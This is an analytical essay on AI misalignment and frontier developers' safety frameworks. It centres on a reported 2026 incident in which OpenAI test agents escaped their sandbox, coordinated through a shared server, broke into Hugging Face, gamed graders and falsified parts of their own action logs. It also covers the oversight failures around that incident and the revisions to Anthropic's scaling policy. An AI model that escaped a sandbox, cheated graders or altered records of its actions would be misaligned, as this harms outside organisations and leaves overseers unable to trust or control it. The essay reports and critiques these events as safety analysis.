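The threats in the last section all involve people using an AI model to do harm. Misalignment, where a model departs from its developer's intentions, can cause harm without anyone misusing the model. It matters most for agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by running programs, searching for files and using other tools.

### From one decisive moment to a series of systems

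How a developer prepares for a misaligned system depends on how it expects AI to progress. In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it no longer expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, to arrive in a single moment. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

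If the decisive system arrives suddenly, a developer can learn little from earlier ones, so it can only practise by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, the next system's problems should appear in milder form in the current one, and a developer can learn about them by releasing that system and observing it. OpenAI concluded that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

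Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, disputed this history. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared lessons at each one, which already fitted the newer philosophy (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI seems to have reworded the passage. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* quotes a version in which the old view led to "disproportionate" caution and OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. In the later version, these phrases are "outsized" and "initially didn't release".

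The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, objected in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that OpenAI had not explained what "continuous" meant and that its plan relied on unproven assumptions. The first objection has some merit, because progress can be continuous and still too fast for a company that takes weeks to act on a warning.

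OpenAI listed three kinds of failure: misuse by people, misaligned AI and disruption of society. It defined misalignment broadly, as behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". An agent that deletes someone's files to make room for its own work would count as misaligned, even if it was not trying to escape human control. OpenAI also planned to study dangerous behaviour by "safely testing models in secure environments", which works only if the models stay inside those environments.

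### Misalignment in the frameworks

Google DeepMind's framework first addressed misuse. In February 2025 the company added deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). It proposed monitoring for when models could reason about means and ends well enough to do this.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* to add harmful manipulation and further protocols for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. But the framework calls its misalignment levels exploratory and "for illustration only". Unlike most of its other levels, they are not part of explicit criteria for how much risk is acceptable.

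Anthropic's current policy has a threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, as well as thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. OpenAI's 2025 framework required adequate safeguards before the release of a model that reached the High threshold, but required them during development only if the model reached Critical. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release could therefore reach High without having to meet the requirement.

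### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that limit what the agents can affect. For cyber tests, it switched off some of its other safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities, which made the sandbox more important.

OpenAI had considered that agents might make unauthorised connections to the outside world. In its technical report, OpenAI explained it had balanced security against usefulness "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". For example, agents needed to install software, so they had access to a shared internal server that supplied it. OpenAI assumed they could not use this server to connect to the outside world or to contact agents working on other tasks.

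Both assumptions failed in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test called ExploitGym, in which agents must find and exploit flaws in software. The agents used the shared server as a message board and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into live systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took credentials, some internal data and private code. An internal research model carried out most of the activity, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part.

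The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

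Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI stopped the test in response to an alert about unusual activity on its own network. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

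OpenAI (2026) took nine days after the first break-in to discover that its own agents had done it, and disclosed its role a day later, on 21 July.

### What METR found

OpenAI invited two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, working from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done and written. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

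The agents divided up the work. METR estimated that one coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the group. Most tests judge each agent separately, so they would have missed what these agents could achieve together.

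METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts, agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI wrote that no attempt it had seen altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two findings may be compatible, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI and METR also emphasise different motives. OpenAI called looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's finding that most agents already had the answers supports METR's reading. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

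METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. It delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR said nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting choices.

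The review's narrow scope is a bigger limitation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for a review of only 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal starting date as 26 June, but almost all the transcripts it read were from 7 July or later. The review did not cover earlier incidents during training or OpenAI's own investigation. The public account of how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

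### The warnings before the attack

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. The technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident were unaware of the board or its significance |
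| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After the shared server failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and closed the known holes, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the test and made the link to Hugging Face the next day |

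The decision of 27 June is the clearest sign that OpenAI's staff had treated a smaller incident as acceptable. The responders knew that agents were communicating through the server and using it to reach other parts of the network, but the test continued. This resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA, but OpenAI's record covers only weeks and contains no written limits that staff loosened one by one.

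The staff's misreading of the alert may also have been understandable. A hacking test sets off alarms even when every agent stays where it should, so one more alarm is weak evidence of an escape. The discovery on 5 July was much stronger evidence, because the agents had taken over a server that was not one of their targets. Responders treated it as a security fault and repaired the server, but did not address the agents' tendency to look for a way out. Agents were back on the internet within 47 hours of the new server coming online.

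*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused employees' access to another model, built for long tasks, after they saw failures that its tests had missed. Before letting some employees use the model again, the company wrote new tests and added a monitor that could halt a session. It published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face. OpenAI was willing to pause a model that misbehaved while employees were using it, but a few weeks earlier it had let similar behaviour continue in a test. Mowshowitz welcomed the pause but warned that patching each new symptom would leave the underlying problem in place.

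Letting a small incident pass carries an extra danger with AI agents, because training can make the behaviour behind it more common. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts and so makes similar behaviour more likely, whereas a damaged O-ring didn't make the next one more likely to erode. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards by breaking out of the limits of their tasks, and that this became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI had also trained that model during the weeks when agents had the unauthorised message board and internet access. The incidents it failed to stop may have helped to teach the behaviour behind the attack.

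OpenAI published two assessments of its response on 26 August. In the blog post it admitted a mistake, writing that, with hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In the technical report it wrote "could have", which does not admit one.

### Misconfigured tests and misaligned agents

A test can go wrong because its designers left out a barrier they thought was there. An agent may then attack a real organisation while following its instructions. This kind of failure calls for better checks on the test. In other cases, the agent works around a barrier that does exist, or does something it recognises is off limits, which calls for changes to the model as well.

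The July attack involved both kinds of failure. OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment:

- cheating to earn a reward
- persisting with tasks that seemed impossible
- communicating without authorisation
- adopting goals from other agents

One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised, but continued. Others called the activity unethical and refused to join. OpenAI had given the agents tasks that may have had no solution, and had left out protections it uses in its products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the test's infrastructure.

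Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI also denied that its models had acted with malice. Both may be right, but a model can be misaligned without malice under OpenAI's 2025 definition. The agents do not fit Google DeepMind's description of a system that deliberately undermines human control. They tried to deceive an automated grader, but OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive people.

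Anthropic's incidents began earlier and took longer to become public. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reported that Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Malicious software published by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic had wrongly assumed, much as OpenAI had, that a model under test could not harm anyone outside the test. But a breach during a misconfigured test is weaker evidence of misalignment, unless the model had reason to know that its targets were real.

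eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that Meta had also revealed a model reaching real organisations during tests. eWeek concluded that the risk was industry-wide. Incidents at three companies make it hard to blame one careless team, but they don't establish a common cause.

### Pauses and new rules

OpenAI revised its threat model in the August technical report. It wrote that organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated cyberattacks need continuous human direction, or that the limits of human attention and coordination will slow such attacks. It advised organisations to prepare for groups of agents that share discoveries, whether a criminal sent the agents or they escaped from a test.

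OpenAI also now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. Constantin reported that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Such rules might have changed the outcome on 27 June.

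OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic took similar steps, announcing in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted external cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September, soon after the new rules were introduced, a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI's monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. In July, by contrast, agents had been on the internet for 11 days before an alert exposed them. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then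 stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days.

A month after OpenAI announced that it was strengthening the sandbox, the sandbox failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed almost at once and stopped. That response is better evidence of a changed threat model than the August replays, in which OpenAI ran its improved monitors on the July records and found that they would have raised the alarm in time. OpenAI had tuned those monitors with the July attack in mind, so they were likely to catch it.

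On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. A safety case is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration and was still developing a framework to formalise the practice. Six weeks earlier, it had announced a rewrite of its main safety framework.

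### Since October 2026

By November part of that aspiration had become a working rule. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Every research job that involves agents must have an approved safety case before it can run. How much this requirement protects anyone depends on what the approvers demand, since staff could treat the safety case as a form to fill in.

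On 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. Its models in frontier training no longer have access to the live internet. OpenAI had also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

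OpenAI also changed its categories of misalignment. On 29 October it reorganised its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI acknowledged that current models do not yet fully reflect the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

The old Model Spec listed three sources of risk: misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the new list has manipulation by third parties, harmful instructions from users or developers, and failures that originate with the model. Third-party manipulation fits the July attack, in which agents took orders from other agents. The last category combines misaligned goals with execution errors, which Mowshowitz would have kept separate.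 Investigators need that distinction because a model that misreads its instructions requires a different remedy from one that understands them but doesn't follow them.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a full count of its incidents. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* mentioned "other misaligned model activity" besides the Hugging Face attack. California sued the company in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and blamed a culture that put growth ahead of safety. These are allegations, and the number depends on what the state counts as an incident.

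OpenAI's statements about the July attack also need careful reading. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* credits the company with dating its corrections and reports its statement that Astra was not involved. The technical report is consistent with that statement, but adds that a different model from Astra's family took part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

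OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its internal models and systems. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. As ITPro describes them, these assignments cover models and safeguards, so the organisations may not find out why staff let the tests continue in June and July.

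Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks. It said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that relays TechCrunch. By that account, the delay is not evidence that the summer's breaches changed Anthropic's plans.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they have adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems, and that the first limit would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI still pictures a series of systems, as it did in March 2025, but it no longer thinks that learning from one system is enough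 to justify building the next.

OpenAI suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published figures because they come from its internal code. The company also left open who would enforce the limits.

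## When declaring a danger is costly to the developer

Any rule that makes further development depend on adequate safeguards, like the one OpenAI proposed in November, gives a developer a reason to avoid finding its safeguards inadequate. This pressure differs from the fear of losing credibility, because a developer that reports a new danger may have made no mistake and may even improve its reputation. But the report can still commit it to months of expensive work.

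### The price of a finding

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to declare that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Declaring costs it *C* whether or not the model is really dangerous, because it must then pay for stronger security, restrict the product or stop training. Staying silent about a real danger costs it *H*, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own business. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, silence costs *pH* on average, so the developer declares only if

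*p* > *C*/*H*.

With *H* at 10 and *C* at 1, the developer declares once it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. If *C* rises to 5, it waits until the danger is more than 50% likely. If *C* is above 10, it never declares, however strong the evidence. Attaching harsher duties to a threshold in the hope of making people safer may therefore make the developer less likely to ever report crossing it.

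*H* includes only the developer's own losses. If the public would lose 100 and *C* is still 5, declaring the danger benefits society on balance once it is more than 5% likely, but the developer still waits until it is 50% likely.

Lighter duties lead to earlier declarations but prevent less harm. Suppose strict duties (*C* = 5) would prevent 90 of the 100 units of public harm, and light duties (*C* = 1) would prevent 40:

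| Probability that the danger is real | Average harm prevented under strict duties | Average harm prevented under light duties |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 (the developer stays silent) | 12 |
| 60% | 54 | 24 |

Light duties do better while the developer is unsure, and strict duties do better once it is fairly convinced.

The developer's own staff estimate *p*, which the calculation treats as given. They choose the tests and how hard to push the model in them. The developer can also rewrite the threshold. A high *C* can therefore distort the evidence and the definition of danger as well as the final decision.

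### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced that version with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which contains no such general promise.

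Anthropic's old promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces how it grew. At first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the policy's second version, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act.

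Anthropic justified the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on every developer, so one company can't make it low by itself. If a careful company pauses and the others continue, the least careful ones determine how fast AI development moves. The careful company also can no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

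In its announcement, Anthropic added that some of the safeguards it had planned for later thresholds might be impossible for one company alone. It cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protecting a model from theft by the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic decided against defining its future safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, because it considered this contrary to the policy's purpose.

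The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. That may be true, but any developer could say the same of itself, and each has a commercial reason to believe it. The argument also rests on the assumption that a pause would achieve little. Williams and Freund think a pause could have been a credible warning that prompted others to act, though they also doubt Anthropic would ever have paused.

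### The pressure to find nothing

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, began pushing for a new policy the next month and led the rewrite. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives his personal account of why the old policy had to be replaced.

Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security ready by then without a pause, potentially of several years, or a roughly equivalent slowdown. Declaring a model over the line could therefore be extremely damaging to the company, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities and that safeguards were on track. In the terms used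 above, *C* had become very large. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

His report of the pressure is fairly credible because it reflects badly on his employer. But he was also arguing for a policy he had led, and he gave distorted risk assessment as one of his main reasons for it. His denial is harder to check, because this kind of pressure could affect many small decisions, such as whether to run another test or how to describe a borderline result, and each could look reasonable to the person making it.

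Karnofsky thinks at least some companies close behind the leaders in the race to build powerful AI would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. On this point he disagrees with Anthropic's official account, which describes the race as mainly a coordination problem, in which each developer would slow down if it could rely on the others to do the same. If he is right, a pause by Anthropic alone would achieve less, but so would any promise to be careful only if everyone else is.

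He also says that loosening a policy can damage a developer's credibility. He had always expected the first policy to need changes, and was frustrated that people treated any loosening as dishonourable. He wanted them to judge the changes on their merits, because he thought an organisation whose staff are afraid to admit mistakes will keep rules that don't work. The revision took a year, and he says fear of looking unprincipled made it harder. He adds that the old policy was also harder to apply honestly because people feared its consequences.

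Hindsight explains only part of the redesign. Karnofsky writes that even when he first promoted these policies, he thought companies could not achieve protection from state-backed thieves if powerful AI arrived very soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting companies to object to unrealistic demands or work something out later.

### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it promises to maintain its current safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, and it now recommends that the industry adopt security good enough to keep most state-backed attackers from stealing models.

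Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap are meant to serve much of the purpose of the old promise. Karnofsky expects honest Risk Reports to be easier to write when no conclusion automatically forces the company to stop. The Roadmap is a public list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. There is no fixed penalty for missing one, so the pressure to meet them comes from embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews.

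In the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't carry it out. One early goal was to launch unusually ambitious security projects, and Anthropic completed it by choosing two and starting work on them, which a company can do without making its models any safer yet. Its goal of outperforming outsiders at finding ways round its safeguards, which it met in October, did require a result.

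Anthropic will still delay its models in some circumstances, which depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of safety, and to delay as needed |
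| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

"Highly capable" here means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams. The first promise will rarely apply in a close race, and one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of making a strong argument, the chance that all five could do so would be about one in three. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) added that the company could pause in other cases, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

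### When the other developers are no safer

Arguments from marginal risk can go wrong when every developer relies on them. Suppose five developers offer equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one that has no safeguards. If four have none, the fifth adds no risk by removing its own. Once all five lack safeguards, no single developer can reduce the risk by restoring its own. Each developer has estimated its own marginal risk correctly, but together the five have made the attack possible.

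The new policy makes this argument harder to use quietly. If Anthropic thinks the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of continuing, and list what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must also approve the decision, so it isn't left to the executives alone, though the board still has to consider the company's survival.

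Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may reduce its own requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI therefore starts with a full set of requirements and can lower them after a competitor acts. Anthropic's old exception worked in roughly the same way. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from a lower level and goes higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead. OpenAI's approach requires the developer to justify each reduction, whereas under Anthropic's current approach someone has to show that the conditions for a stricter standard have been met.

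If two developers have clauses like OpenAI's, the requirement to remain more protective prevents them from weakening their safeguards indefinitely in response to each other, since each would have to keep stronger safeguards than the other. But both could still weaken their safeguards towards the level of a third developer that has hardly any.

### Better honesty or a broken promise?

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but became more positive after studying it. As they saw it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it and later used the exception. The second choice would have given the company an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They preferred that it drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They also valued that Risk Reports cover some models Anthropic uses only internally.

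They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting to such risks in a report would cause less alarm than breaking a promise. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain level. If collective action is the problem, they added, the company should campaign harder for regulation.

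Critics objected more strongly to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. One commenter on Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The commenter had repeatedly warned that Anthropic could not meet its targets for security against states and would change them, and says employees dismissed this. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of a binding promise. The written exception is a reasonable defence against the charge that the company broke the policy's terms, but it doesn't address the complaint of people who relied on what employees told them.

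In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. He relays Peter Wildeford's point that if Anthropic won't follow the rules it recommends for everyone even while it leads, its experiment in self-governance has largely failed. He also relays an argument from a critic who writes as aysja, which starts from the claim that Anthropic apparently doesn't trust itself to measure capabilities accurately when the result might trigger a pause.

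That argument exposes a gap in the case for the rewrite. If a company can't be relied on to assess itself when a lot is at stake, it can reduce the stakes, as Anthropic did, or have someone else make the assessment, which Anthropic did less of at first. Version 3.0 required a full external review only for some reports on "highly capable" models, and Anthropic decides which models qualify. A finding of danger still brings an extra burden, though a much lighter one than a pause.

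Karnofsky defends the delay in making reviews compulsory. He argues that an outsider with access to Anthropic's secrets could criticise the company unfairly, and it could hardly reply without revealing them. Suitable reviewers are also scarce, partly because Anthropic's employees have friends at many AI safety nonprofits and may become major donors to them. These difficulties are real, and Anthropic did arrange METR's August review before its policy required one. But difficulty in finding a good reviewer doesn't explain why the company should decide when a review is needed.

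### The moving threshold for automated research

AI that can do AI research could speed up every other danger on a developer's list. It's also hard to define a threshold for it, which makes this a good place to look for a developer moving the line to avoid crossing it. Anthropic's definitions have changed as follows:

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Lower level: fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Higher level: dramatically speeding up AI development |
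| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress at twice the rate expected without significant help from AI |
| 3.4, July 2026 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed significantly |

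Since version 3.1, the test of speed has also required that automation could plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 changed other parts of the policy.

The effect of the later revisions depends on how fast AI would be advancing without AI's help. In this invented example, both the 2018–2024 rate and the fastest earlier sustained rate are 10 units a year. The last three columns give the rate of progress needed to cross the threshold:

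| Rate today without AI's help | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, because other sources of progress are drying up | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 15, because companies have more chips and staff | 20 | 30 | 30 |

In the first row, AI could double the rate from 5 to 10 while overall progress looked no faster. That would cross the threshold under version 3.1 but not under version 3.4. Anthropic explained in July that it had never meant to include this case. It wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors at an ever faster pace. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress may continue at its old rate.

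The explanation is reasonable, and Anthropic gave it openly, but the added condition can only make the test of speed harder to meet. Anthropic also used to require that further acceleration "could" follow, and now requires that it "seems likely". The same edit can both clarify a threshold and make it harder to reach. The new definition could also miss a danger. If a chip shortage were hiding AI's contribution and then ended, progress could suddenly speed up before the threshold had been met.

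In April, Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications but acknowledged that some changes to this threshold were substantive. These made the threshold easier to cross in one row of the example and harder in the other. They also added replacing all research staff as a second way to cross it. One wouldn't expect these changes from a company simply trying to escape its own rule.

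The more important change came in February, when Anthropic removed the lower level, which models were closest to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could automate an entry-level researcher's work, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic no longer promises this, although it recommends a strong argument at the remaining threshold and may address some of the same issues in its Risk Reports.

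Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes about individual models, show how difficult that judgement had become. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in early February 2026, the company concluded that the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. The model had scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could become such a replacement within three months. In April, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos Preview had not crossed the new threshold either, but it was less confident than it had been about earlier models.

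Employees who use a model every day know its weaknesses well, so the survey is useful evidence. But these conclusions relied on the opinions of people whose company would be worse off with a different answer. By Karnofsky's account, the pressure would be strongest in this situation. There is no public evidence that this pressure changed either result.

A few months later, after METR had questioned the August Risk Report, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its early-warning threshold for automated research. This fits the *C*/*H* rule, because the new policy no longer included a general promise to pause after such a finding. The policy mostly called for projects the company had already planned, such as keeping complete records of its AI development and having AI check them for problems. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that hides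 a known risk from investors can be sued. Staying silent had probably become riskier as declaring the danger became less burdensome, so we can't tell from this episode which change mattered more.

Google DeepMind made its threshold for automated research less specific. An earlier version gave a doubling ("2x") of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, and a later version dropped the number. Because it was only an example, dropping it didn't necessarily raise the threshold, but it did remove a figure that outsiders could compare with the company's results. Anthropic's definition is more detailed, but outsiders can't easily check it either, because nobody can observe how fast research would have gone without AI.

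### When Anthropic accepted the cost

The best evidence against a simple reading of the rule is Anthropic's decision to activate ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that its model would help novices make weapons. Karnofsky describes what this involved. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff dealt with complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who deserved an exemption, and made sure companies reselling the models used the same protections.

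He believes Anthropic would not have achieved such strong protection without a policy much like its old one. The goal was public and the leaders supported it, so employees with other priorities had to cooperate. Researchers developed the filters largely because the policy created pressure to resist misuse. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The commenter who criticised the rewrite doubts that the safeguards achieve much. The commenter guesses that a determined person could get round any model's protections in about ten hours, but admits to having thought about the subject for only about five.

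This decision is consistent with the rule, because *C* was moderate. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced the safeguards at reasonable cost. In the same month, it also narrowed the security standard, which no longer covered model theft by sophisticated employees. The company reasoned that the dangers came mostly from misuse by large numbers of people or from the AI itself, and did not depend much on theft. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just as it was about to apply.

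The evidence suggests that a conditional promise can make a company do difficult safety work when that work is expensive but possible. If the company can comply only by stopping development for years, the promise is more likely to bias its assessment of the danger or be withdrawn before it applies.

Anthropic later slowed down even though no threshold required it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a six-week delay in training. Six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that it is moving more than 100 additional employees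 to safety work.

Anthropic had joined the stock market 11 days earlier, so the delay shows it was willing to risk disappointing new shareholders. This weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for any one company to slow down. But it doesn't test the *C*/*H* rule directly, because Anthropic said no incident had prompted the delay. The company chose the timing and length itself, which is much easier to bear than having to pause until it solves a problem that may have no solution.

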